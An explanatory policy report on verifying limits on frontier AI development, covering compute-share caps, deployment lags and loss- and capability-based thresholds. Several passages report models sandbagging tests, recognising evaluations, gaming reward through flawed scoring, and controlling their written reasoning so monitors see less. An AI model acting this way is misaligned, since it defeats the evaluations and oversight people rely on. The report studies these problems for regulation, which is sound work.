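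According to Lifland, the auditor has to confirm both that the computing it can see matches the reported shares and that the company isn't using other computing it can't see. This is the problem of declared and undeclared activity, applied to a company instead of a state. Logs help mostly with the first task. For the second, the auditor needs the company's contracts for rented chips and an inventory of the chips it owns.

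Anthropic has set a precedent for this level of outside access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported in October 2026 that the company gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to what its own risk teams have. METR can publish without prior approval, subject to redactions of, among other things, customer data and some details of model architecture. An auditor of research compute would need many of the same sensitive details to judge what a project was for, so its public report might give the final percentages without the evidence behind them.

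### What a 15% cap would do

Disclosure alone does not slow AI development. In a blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", a rapid acceleration driven by AI that improves AI, by about a year. They say they are not very confident in any given detail.

The estimate is for a cap that starts within weeks and that companies obey. No company has published a disclosure of this kind, let alone had one audited, so a binding cap in January is unrealistic. A later start would presumably gain less time, because more of the acceleration would already have happened.

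For the company in the example, a cap of 15% would cut research computing to about 23% of its former level. But because the cap is on a share, the amount of research computing allowed would grow with the company's total compute. If that total then tripled each year, as Epoch AI estimates the world's stock did in 2025, research computing would return to its former level in about 16 months. The cap would also allow larger companies more research than smaller ones. A company with four million H100-equivalents could use 600,000 for research, while one with 400,000 could use 60,000.

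A limit in chip-hours would avoid the drift, but regulators would have to choose a number for each company or give everyone the same one. A share is easier to agree on, and it leaves companies free to buy as many chips as they like to serve customers. Regulators would still have to specify whether idle chips count toward the total. In the example, 15% of all the company's chips is about 16% of the chips in use. That difference is small, but it would be larger for a company with many new chips not yet switched on.

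The year's delay is longer than American developers' lead over Chinese ones, which ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts at six to seven months. ChinaTalk still thinks a cap on American companies alone would give up part of the lead but probably not all of it. Each step up in capability takes multiplicatively more compute, so giving up a large share of its compute sets a company back less than one might expect. Chinese developers also learn a great deal from American models, and would have less to learn from if those models improved more slowly. ChinaTalk estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind without that help.

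Larsen and Dean themselves think a year would most likely not be enough to prevent AI systems from taking over. They would use it to set up a more durable arrangement, such as the treaty MIRI drafted.

### What a 6% error means for the cap

Dean and Larsen think their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown. Companies have limited reason to misstate their figures when they only have to report them, but a much stronger reason once a cap slows their progress. Dean and Larsen estimate that additional auditing measures could hold the error to about 6% even then.

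A specification has to state whether a 6% error means six percentage points of the company's total compute or 6% of the figure it reports. In the first case, a company that reports using 15% of its compute for research could really be using 21%, which is 40% more than the rule allows. If the company had a million H100-equivalents, the excess would be 60,000 chips, which at 40% utilisation could complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 48 days. In the second case, the true share would be at most about 16%, an excess few people would care about.

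On the less favourable interpretation, the auditor could still easily confirm that a company had made a large change, since even 21% is less than a third of the 66% in the example. But the audit couldn't tell a company that kept to 15% from one that used 20%, so the parties would have to choose between the risk of missing violations and the risk of accusing honest companies. They could be sure of catching every company above 15% only if they treated any reading above 9% as a breach. If they wanted never to accuse an honest company, they would have to tolerate readings up to 21%, and a company whose true share was 27% might then pass.

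The same six-point error matters more under a stricter cap. Lifland gives a 10% cap as an example of a consistent limit, and the error would be 60% of that. Under a 5% cap, a company could use more than twice its allowance and the auditor would be unable to prove it.

Averaging a year's 26 reports would reduce a random error of six points to about 1.2, but the errors that matter most would probably persist from one report to the next. A project put in the wrong category in January will probably still be there in June, and computing that never appears in the logs will be missing from all 26 reports. American seismologists' estimates of Soviet nuclear tests had the same problem, because they relied on a formula that fitted Nevada but not Kazakhstan, and more readings could not correct it.

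Dean and Larsen worry especially about misclassification and the use of outside computing, because both can happen without anyone deciding to deceive. Staff under a tight cap will look for reasons why their project isn't capabilities research. Dean and Larsen recommend that each report state explicitly that the company isn't doing either.

### Where capabilities research begins

Nobody needs a philosophical definition to classify the training of a larger flagship model. The trouble is with ordinary work that has two effects, as in these cases:

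- Engineers find a way to serve customers with half the chips. The same change lets researchers generate twice as many practice attempts for reinforcement learning.
- A safety team teaches a model to follow instructions more reliably, which also makes it a better research assistant.
- Testers look for dangerous skills in a new model, and their results show its developers where it is weak.
- A coding agent repairs the billing system in the morning and the training software in the afternoon.

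Dean and Larsen propose a broad test: computing counts as capabilities research if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety. This includes experiments on algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and any internal use of AI that serves these purposes. The efficiency work and the instruction-following research would both count. The tests for dangerous skills would count if the developers used the results to improve the model. The coding agent's day would have to be split into work that counts and work that doesn't, and the links between log entries would help with this.

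The authors concede that a precise definition is hard to give and that there are many edge cases. They argue that the exact line matters little as long as a company can't make large capability gains with the compute left outside the cap. That seems right as a standard for judging the whole scheme, but it's less useful to an auditor who has to classify a single project.

The definition of capabilities compute is hard to apply consistently. It covers anything with "any positive capabilities effects", but excludes other research if its effects on capabilities are "minimal" and internal inference if they are not "significant". A project with a small but real effect counts toward the cap under the first phrase but may not under the other two. Two honest auditors could disagree about it, and under a 15% cap the company would have much to gain from hiring the more lenient one.

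A broad definition settles most doubts against the company, much as the START treaty counted an empty launcher as full. This makes relabelling harder, but it also makes safety research with useful side effects compete for the same 15% as work aimed purely at capability. A manager who has to make cuts may well cut the safety research, which is the opposite of what the cap is for. If the rule exempted anything done mainly for safety, whether work counted toward the cap would depend on the company's stated purpose.

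A regulator could borrow from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which defines chemical weapons in general terms but uses lists of chemicals to direct inspections. It could list work that counts as capabilities research unless the company shows otherwise, such as any reinforcement learning on a frontier model. A second list would cover work that doesn't count unless the auditor finds a problem, such as running a misuse classifier. Disputes would then be limited to work on neither list. Both lists would need updating far more often than the chemical ones.

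The AI Futures Project's earlier plan included a blunter option that avoids most of this sorting. During a temporary pause on improving frontier models, companies might have to use all their compute for inference. Any research job would then be a breach, so an auditor wouldn't have to assess individual projects. But much of reinforcement learning is inference, so the auditor would still have to establish that the inference was for customers and that nobody trained on the results. A serious drawback is that the rule would also stop safety research that needs its own training runs.

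### Waiting periods before new models do research

A deployment lag limits which models can do AI research, but not how much research is done. For a set time after developers finish a new model, they may not use it to help build more capable ones. This targets the feedback loop in which each model speeds up work on the next.

In November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) included such a speed limit among five principles for legislation. Amodei recommended starting at 60 to 90 days and letting a qualified agency lengthen the wait substantially. The limit would apply to frontier models with "significantly greater capabilities" than earlier ones. As an experiment, Anthropic would adopt a 14-day wait on its own and might increase it over time. Alignment, security and other safety work would be exempt.

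A lag looks easier to check than a cap, because the auditor doesn't have to add up all the company's computing or convert between types of chip. The auditor would search logs of the kind Dean and Larsen describe for the new model's name during the two-week lag, see who used it, and trace any research jobs it started. A single such job would be a breach, just as a single SS-20 missile was under the INF Treaty.

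But the search finds only what is in the logs. Lifland points out that a company could run the restricted model on computers the auditor doesn't know about, so the auditor needs the full inventory anyway. The auditor also has to separate internal from external use, in case a model already on sale does research that the company then uses. Lifland therefore treats compute accounting as the foundation for lags as well as caps.

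The lag also has the boundary problem, because if the safety team may use the new model from the first day, someone has to decide what counts as safety work. Developers save many versions of a model during training, so a law would have to specify which one starts the waiting period. It would also have to specify how much better a model must be to count as "significantly" more capable, since a company might improve its research assistant in many small steps, none of which triggered a wait. Setting that threshold depends on measuring what models can do.

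Lifland estimated what the lags would achieve, on the generous assumption that they began in January 2027 and covered every incremental improvement.

| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of wide distributions. The lag delays full automation of research by roughly one waiting period and the later milestone by perhaps two. The same group estimates that Larsen and Dean's 15% cap would cause a delay of about a year, though for a milestone the group defines differently. The comparison also comes from people who favour caps, but it is consistent with how the two rules work, because researchers under a lag can keep working at full strength with the previous model.

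### Who can see whether a company waited?

The sharpest criticism of Anthropic's measures is that outsiders can't check them. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post by a software engineer who uses Anthropic's products, observes that nobody outside the company saw the original November date for pretraining or will see when it begins. Anthropic also decides alone when its security and safety work is good enough to proceed. The post notes that Amodei's essay doesn't say that anyone checks the 14 days, logs which jobs used the new model, or publishes the log. The essay does suggest that an evaluator could judge the line between safety and capabilities work.

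The criticism is fair as far as the public is concerned, but some outside evidence suggests the pretraining delay was real. Anthropic had already said in the filing for its stock-market listing in October that it had put off pretraining a new base model for more than a month. Tech Trenches accepts that something probably did change, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. This slightly supports Dean and Larsen's view that compute reports belong in financial disclosures.

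METR's staff might be able to check the 14 days with their existing access. If Anthropic kept a log of every job that used a new model and let METR compare it with the company's chip inventory, METR could confirm compliance in a short public statement without revealing any research. Checking a two-week experiment this way would take little effort, and it would show whether the logs are good enough before a law depends on them. Amodei himself writes that self-regulation by large technology companies is not a complete solution.

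### Thresholds on what automated research does

The Institute for Progress (IFP) has a plan that depends on thresholds for the automated research activities likely to pose severe risks, rather than on limiting research compute or delaying every new model. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move resources from that activity to spreading existing AI more widely or to research that makes further automation safer. Companies below the thresholds would carry on as before. IFP stresses that even a "paced" version of automated research might improve models much faster than today.

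The advantage of a threshold is that it slows only the work that appears dangerous. It might also let people with different expectations agree. Someone who thinks automated research will never speed up progress much loses nothing by accepting a threshold they expect no company to reach.

But IFP leaves open whether the rule should apply to research above a certain speed or to research on particular capabilities. If it applied to particular capabilities, an auditor could work from project logs and would face the same classification disputes as under a cap. If it applied to speed, the auditor would have to measure how fast research is going and how much of that speed is due to AI.

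METR's study of Anthropic gives an idea of how precisely research speedup can be measured at present. After more than two months inside the company, METR's investigators had a best estimate that research was going about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. If a threshold had required action at a doubling, they could not have said whether it had been crossed. Anthropic's own index, as reported by Tech Trenches, shows Claude leading 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. That number is more exact, but it depends on what the company means by "leading".

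Anthropic's voluntary safety policy already has a threshold of this kind, which refers to "dramatic acceleration". According to thezvi, METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote after the November report that, from her reading of the report and the policy, Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. A specification should make clear in advance what counts as crossing it. A cap on compute avoids this question because it applies however fast the research is going, but for the same reason companies would have to slow down even if the danger turned out to be small.

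IFP's more immediate recommendations would make either approach easier. It wants companies to publish information on how far they have automated their research, which could include compute disclosures. It also proposes a consortium of government and industry to build verification tools, including a fully verifiable data centre. If several companies logged their research jobs in a common format for a year, regulators could see how often the borderline cases come up and how much compute they involve before deciding whether to base a limit on a share of compute, a waiting time or a particular activity.

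## Can a limit be set on what models can do?

A capability limit forbids anyone to build or use a model whose abilities exceed an agreed level. It restricts the result, whereas compute caps and waiting periods restrict how a company works. That is closer to what people fear, since a model that can break into a power company's network is dangerous however little computing went into it. But ability has no natural unit, so negotiators would have to pick either a general measure of how good a model is or a list of tests for particular skills. In late 2026 the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic argued in public about one general measure, pretraining loss.

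### What pretraining loss measures

A language model reads text as tokens, and before each token it assigns a probability to every possible next one. Pretraining loss is the average penalty for the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

*L* = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*(token *i*, given all earlier tokens)

*N* is the number of tokens in the test text, and *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. If a model gives three correct tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1, the penalties are 0.69, 0.11 and 2.30, and the loss is 1.03. Perplexity is *e*<sup>*L*</sup>, so "log-perplexity" is another name for the loss. A perplexity of 2 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens.

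Before post-training, developers compute the base model's loss on held-out text, which the model did not see in training. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's figures, measured on its own code, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Abilities that appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
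| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A 2026 model | about 0.76 | 2.1 | Solutions to open problems in mathematics |
| Still to come | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Unknown |

### OpenAI's proposal

Pachocki wants developers to adopt common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would stay within each limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone, then move on to the next limit. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, programs that check a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct.

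The threshold and the milestone are both still unspecified. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" in the window from 0.68 to 0.70, possibly ones that nobody is testing for yet, but he doesn't call the window a limit. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that several OpenAI employees soon said they weren't making a specific proposal. The milestone needs to be defined as carefully as the threshold, because if it is vague, companies can declare their monitoring good enough as soon as the limit starts to constrain them.

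There may be little time to fill in the blanks. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's 13 published models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. OpenAI's unreleased November model is at 0.732. OpenAI would enter the window in about two and a half months at the new rate, or almost a year and a half at the old one.

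But the steep line covers less than a year and may not last. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research and spare computing power at once. Pachocki's explanation is similar. He credits mostly long-term research and investment in compute, with automation playing a smaller part. If so, the fall should slow once OpenAI has caught up. The measurements may also contain errors. thezvi mentions a worry that OpenAI did not correct for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how its models divide text into tokens, and says the company admits that its held-out text is small.

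### Comparing one company's loss with another's

Suppose two developers test their models on the same text. One uses tokens that average four bytes (a byte is roughly one letter of English), and its model has a loss of 0.8 per token. The other uses three-byte tokens, and its model has a loss of 0.6 per token. Both come to 0.2 per byte, so the models predict the text equally well. Yet only the second developer would breach a rule that loss must not fall below 0.7 per token.

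This problem already exists in practice, because Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, as Davidmanheim points out. A developer could also escape a per-token limit by switching to longer tokens. Both problems are easy to fix by dividing the total loss over a text by its number of bytes, which is the same for every developer.

The text itself is a harder problem. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of Anthropic's reply, gives a loss of 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's own capability index rates the two models similarly, at 179.4 and 176.4, so a difference in ability can't explain such a large gap in loss.

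A common limit therefore requires testing every model on the same text. OpenAI's code is a good private test because no rival has trained on it, but sharing it would reveal the code and spoil the test. A test on code also favours developers who train heavily on code. Pachocki warns that GPT-2 and GPT-3 predict code worse than their general abilities would suggest, because of what they trained on. A shared text would probably have to mix code, prose and several languages, and be newer than any model's training data.

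It must also be long enough that the result is unlikely to be due to luck. If loss varies between documents with a standard deviation of 0.3, the average over 100 documents has a standard error of 0.03, which is half the gap between 0.76 and 0.70. With 10,000 documents, the standard error is 0.003.

The text would have to stay secret because developers subject to a loss limit gain by making their models look worse, and they would be tempted to remove anything resembling the test from their training data. On a leaderboard, by contrast, they gain by training on the test. The neutral data centre that Harack and colleagues propose would suit this measurement well, since the developer would supply the weights, the verifier would supply the text, and the only output would be a single average.

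Another difficulty would remain even with a perfect text. No text is fully predictable, so loss has a floor above zero, and nobody knows where it is. If the floor is 0.5, going from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 23% of the avoidable loss. If it is 0.6, the same step removes 38%. Pachocki expects loss to fall more slowly near the floor, while each small reduction brings a larger gain in ability. Limits set at equal intervals of loss would then permit larger and larger jumps in ability.

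### A limit that stops the weaker model

Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but thought it had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The most obvious is that loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning.

To show this, he set loss beside a capability index, a single score that summarises many tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, combines 37 benchmarks, according to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* It uses item response theory, a method for comparing people who sat different exams. In its simplest form, each model has an ability *C*, each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a steepness *a*, and the expected score is:

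1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*a*(*C* − *D*)</sup>)

A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores. It can therefore place a model with scores on only some of the tests, as hugobowne explains in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Anthropic has its own version, which adds internal benchmarks. 机器之心 lists the results for four OpenAI models.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
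|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to teach o1 and o3 to reason at length before answering. A rule that loss must stay above 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher than GPT-4.5. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet showed the same pattern. All three have a loss of about 0.279, while their scores rise from 130 to 132.9 to 140.5.

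These cases date from 2024 and early 2025, when reasoning models were new and OpenAI's pretraining was barely improving, so they probably show loss at its least reliable as a guide to capability. Loss and capability scores track each other more closely in Anthropic's 2026 figures. From Fable 5 through Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 to the unreleased November model, loss falls (0.250, 0.248, 0.243, 0.237, 0.225) and the score rises (169.9, 174.6, 177.4, 179.4, 186.3) at every step. However, an internal model from August has both a lower loss and a lower score than Opus 5.5, and the score rose 4.7 points from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 with almost no change in loss.

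In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress a loss limit would still allow, using open-weight reasoning models. Among models with equally good bases, the ECI score rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. The estimate hardly depended on whether the test text was code, web pages or something else, which should make it somewhat easier to choose a shared text.

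If the result carries over to the leading companies, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, capping loss would at most halve the speed of progress. The slowdown could be smaller because companies would put more effort into whatever the cap didn't restrict. Epoch AI finds that the best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year, so under a cap they might gain about 7.

### Gaming the number

Kaplan's next objection is an instance of Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to manipulate it. Companies have spent years pushing loss down, but under a limit they would want it to look high. Making it look high would do them almost no harm, because neither customers nor staff use a base model directly. A company could change how it reduces the weight adjustments towards the end of pretraining, which affects the final loss. It could also train partly on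 a different objective, or move some ordinary next-token training into the reinforcement-learning stage. These changes need not make the finished product worse. To look weak on a capability index, by contrast, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about its scores.

Davidmanheim thinks loss is harder to game than most other plausible measures, but agrees that a developer could easily sabotage it on a particular text. A verifier with access to the weights could undo some of the simpler tricks by giving a copy of the base model a short, standard course of further training before measuring the loss. The verifier would also need every important saved version of the model, because the line between the stages of training can blur, as Pachocki concedes, and a rule about "the end of pretraining" would let companies decide when that is.

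### Would a loss limit make models less safe?

Kaplan expects a company that can't improve its base model to take a smaller, cheaper one and apply very intense reinforcement learning, which he thinks is the more dangerous route. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement-learning environments (practice tasks with automatic scoring). A flaw in one scoring rule can teach a model to earn points by illegitimate means, and more intense training strengthens that habit.

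His evidence is a set of automated audits of four models given the same post-training. 机器之心 reports their scores for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better: 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. The models built on bigger and better base models behaved better. Kaplan rightly calls this preliminary. It covers four models from one company, and Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to suspect that it was being tested, which may have improved its score.

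OpenAI instead fears that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less evidence for monitors that read it. OpenAI found some decline in how readable GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was, and Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning when asked to. Kaplan accepts the concern but answers that the models that do the monitoring can also improve as pretraining improves. The two companies therefore disagree partly about which kind of progress is riskier, and four audit scores won't resolve that disagreement.

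A loss limit also allows research to continue. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) highlights Kaplan's point that companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train. Lifland described the same overhang when Anthropic delayed its pretraining run.

### What Kaplan would measure instead

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add several other measures:

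- a capability index such as the ECI, taken after post-training
- direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring
- how far AI is speeding up AI research, and how much of that work still involves people

Outside evaluators working inside the companies would check the results, and new models would wait some days before helping with capabilities research.

This set of measures covers far more than loss does, but it isn't yet a limit. Someone has to decide what happens when loss has hardly moved, the index has jumped and the monitoring tests look fine. If any one measure can trigger a stop, four independent measures that each give a false alarm 5% of the time will produce at least one about 19% of the time. If all four must agree, a company can avoid a stop by keeping just one of them low.

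Loss still has some advantages. It is a single number that doesn't run out of hard questions the way benchmarks do. It reflects better algorithms, which a count of training FLOP misses, and this matters now that Anthropic trains most of its models below California's threshold. Developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, when the model is probably less able to act on its own or adjust its behaviour for an assessor. It might also give warning of abilities for which nobody has written a test. Loss therefore looks like the best available tripwire for starting closer scrutiny, but a ceiling on it would miss abilities gained through later reinforcement learning, as o3's were.

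### Testing for particular abilities

Rules could instead name the dangerous skills. Many companies do this voluntarily. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes safety frameworks in which developers specify worrying abilities in advance and say how assessment results will affect their decisions. For biological weapons, assessors may ask novices to simulate the key steps, some with the model's help and some without, and compare the two groups' success rates.

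Such trials closely resemble the actual danger, but they are slow and imprecise. If 10% of people succeed alone and 25% succeed with the model's help, the model has added 15 percentage points. With groups of 50, the margin of error on that difference is also about 15 points. The true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 30 points, so the trial could not show whether the model broke a rule that forbade anything above 10.

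The choice of tasks can also decide the result. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that by October its agents could complete 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. In a breakdown by type of work, they succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, 35% in launching them and 25% in writing code to run models for users. Whether AI broke a rule against doing "more than half" of research tasks would depend on how many of each kind were on the list. The result can also depend on how the rule is worded. Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, according to the company's index, but takes some part in more than 90%, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026).

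### When the tests run out

A test can measure a model only if it includes tasks the model fails. Under the formula behind the capability index, if a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a steepness of 0.1, a model with an ability of 140 scores 50%, one at 150 scores 73%, one at 170 scores 95% and one at 180 scores 98%. The last ten points of ability add only three percentage points to the score, a difference that a few mislabelled questions could hide.

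METR had this problem with its time horizons. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes a suite of 170 tasks, of which 66 took people no more than 30 seconds and only seven were complex research tasks of eight hours or more. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, METR estimated its time horizon at 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 66. With a range that wide, nobody could have told whether the model was within a legal limit of 24 hours.

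METR has since written harder tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that the best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued for a year, the test-makers would need tasks that take a skilled person around 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, and would have to pay people to do them for comparison with the models.

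An index built from many benchmarks lasts longer because its owners can add harder tests, but its scale can shift. Epoch AI scores o3 at 147.1, with a 90% interval from 145.3 to 148.5, while Anthropic's version gives it 149. A ceiling of 148 would therefore allow o3 under Epoch's index and ban it under Anthropic's. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built a similar index to study AI prices and tried leaving out benchmarks whose answers might have leaked into training data. The ranking of models barely changed (the correlation was 0.998), but the distances between models changed enough to move the estimated yearly fall in prices by 0.49 on a logarithmic scale. Such shifts matter little to people who only want to know which model is best, but they can change which models a legal limit bans, because the limit is a fixed point on the scale.

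### How hard to push the model

Elicitation means getting a model to perform at its best by improving its prompts, tools and surrounding software. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) made separate forecasts for low and high elicitation, because the same model can score quite differently depending on the elicitation. Kaplan's comparison between companies is also flawed in this respect, because Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal set-up and OpenAI's models in their public one.

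Kaplan's argument that a company can't easily look weak on an index holds for products on sale, which customers can test for themselves, but it is weaker for internal models. A company could submit an internal model with a mediocre set-up and keep a better one for its own researchers, without degrading the model. A specification would have to state how much effort and compute the assessors may use, and let them use the developer's best tools. It would also have to require new tests after further training, since o1 gained more than 15 points over GPT-4o with no improvement in pretraining loss.

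### Models that suspect a test

Assessors also have to consider whether a model behaves normally while they watch. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes models that recognise a test and adjust to what they think the assessor wants. Unexpectedly, models that often reasoned about being tested respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests remained useful for comparing models, but less useful for estimating how often a given model would misbehave. Test settings that seem realistic to one generation of models can also look artificial to the next.

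That study concerned conduct, whereas tests of ability are vulnerable to sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse than it can. A model might have a reason to sandbag if training has taught it to expect that a high score will get it locked away, and a developer who wants to sell the model might also have a reason to keep its score low. When METR assessed GPT-5 in 2025, it had an AI system review the model's written reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), this review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and it also exposed many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist gave METR further confidence that the results weren't misleading. But such a review works only while models write their reasoning in readable form, and OpenAI expects that readability to deteriorate as loss falls.

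Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, warned in a call for research proposals that capability evaluations were not on track to fill their assigned role in policy. The tests have improved since then, but the models have also become more capable.

### Finding out too late

A capability test needs a finished model, so by the time anyone detects a breach, the forbidden model exists. Thieves can copy its weights, and staff may already be using it. The rule therefore has to specify what happens next, such as requiring the developer to lock the weights away or use the model only for safety research. A limit on loss gives earlier warning, because developers can measure loss during pretraining and forecast its final value. If the rule forbade a loss below 0.70, they could stop a run at 0.71.

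A rule triggered only by public release would take effect even later. In August 2026 Anthropic already had an internal model with a loss of 0.238, almost the same as that of Fable 5.2, its strongest public model. The November model it now uses internally scores 6.9 points higher than Fable 5.2, which is about six months of progress at 14 points a year. Counting unreleased models also raises the estimate of how much Anthropic's progress has sped up. The system card (safety report) for a Claude Haiku model put the speed-up at about 1.7 times. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding more recent internal models raised the estimate to about 1.9.

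A verifier would need a list of every strong model a company has, released or not. To measure loss, it would need the base weights and the training records linking them to the final model. To test abilities, it would need a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests, the model's full reasoning, the developer's best tools, permission to train the model further, and a lot of computing time. METR got part of this at Anthropic. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish of Anthropic saying that METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviewed researchers. McCandlish admits that the company's heavy redactions make METR's work harder for others to check.

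Rival states would find it far easier to arrange measurements of loss than tests of ability. Loss is a single average over a fixed text, so it could be measured in a sealed room. Testing abilities requires open-ended elicitation by skilled people, who would learn a great deal about the other side's best model in the process. Neither method can find an undeclared model.

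## How is a specification written so that it lasts?

A threshold set in training FLOP, chips, research compute or test scores will serve its purpose less well as AI changes. Drafters can slow this decline by choosing carefully what the rule covers, and they can include a procedure for correcting the threshold later.

### Four tests for a definition

When California was preparing its frontier AI law, staff of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, sent the state comments on how to define the models a law covers. Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *LawAI’s comments on the Draft Report*, recommended judging a definition by four qualities:

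- Risk-tracking: how closely the thing measured correlates with the danger.
- Resilience to circumvention: how hard it is to game the measure or slip outside it.
- Clarity: how confidently a company can predict whether the rule applies to it.
- Flexibility: whether the measure stays accurate over time, on its own or through easy updating.

They thought training compute did well on every criterion except flexibility. Direct measures of capability track risk better but are harder to define. Compute now looks like a less reliable guide to risk than they thought, because Anthropic trains most of its models below California's compute threshold.

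A specification that closely matches the danger can be easier to evade than a cruder one. In November 2026, experts advising California's governor recommended giving the state power to cap recursive self-improvement, which Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes as a model designing its own successor without human input. That description is close to what people fear, and better algorithms won't make it obsolete. As a legal definition, it would be easy to evade, because a company could have one engineer approve each design and call the approval human input. A cap on research compute tracks the danger less closely, but a company couldn't avoid it by having an engineer sign off.

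### Duties that rise in steps

A drafter who sets a single threshold must either burden small developers or risk missing dangerous models. Tiers make this choice easier, because a low threshold is more acceptable if it triggers only light duties.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July, sets tiers for developers that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A "large" developer has earned over $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years. It must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it follows the framework. A "very large" developer has earned over $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. A licensed verification organisation also assesses whether its precautions are adequate.

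The lower tier widens coverage, but each threshold gives companies something to dispute or stay just below. A developer with $20 billion in revenue and $9.5 billion in AI spending would remain in the lower tier. The bill closes one loophole by counting AI spending regardless of how the company books it for tax or reporting.

### Joining tests with "and" or "or"

Suppose two independent tests each catch 90% of dangerous developers and wrongly catch 20% of harmless ones. If the rule covers only developers caught by both tests, it covers 81% of the dangerous ones and 4% of the harmless ones. If being caught by either test is enough, it covers 99% and 36%. A company can escape the first rule by staying below the threshold of whichever test is easier to avoid, but to escape the second it has to stay below both thresholds.

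According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework behind Anthropic's draft federal bill covers developers that train very large models and have either more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or more than $1 billion in yearly AI research spending. A start-up that trains such models, spends $2 billion a year on AI research, and earns nothing would be covered. It would not be a "large" developer under the FRONTIER Act, which requires revenue as well as spending.

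Tests joined by "and" can also diverge over time. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and at a cost above $100 million. When lawmakers were debating the bill in 2024, 10<sup>26</sup> operations cost about $100 million, as Mondaq's *California Dreamin'* (2024) observed. If the price of computing then halved, a model trained with 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations would cost about $75 million and fall outside the law, even though it exceeded the compute threshold.

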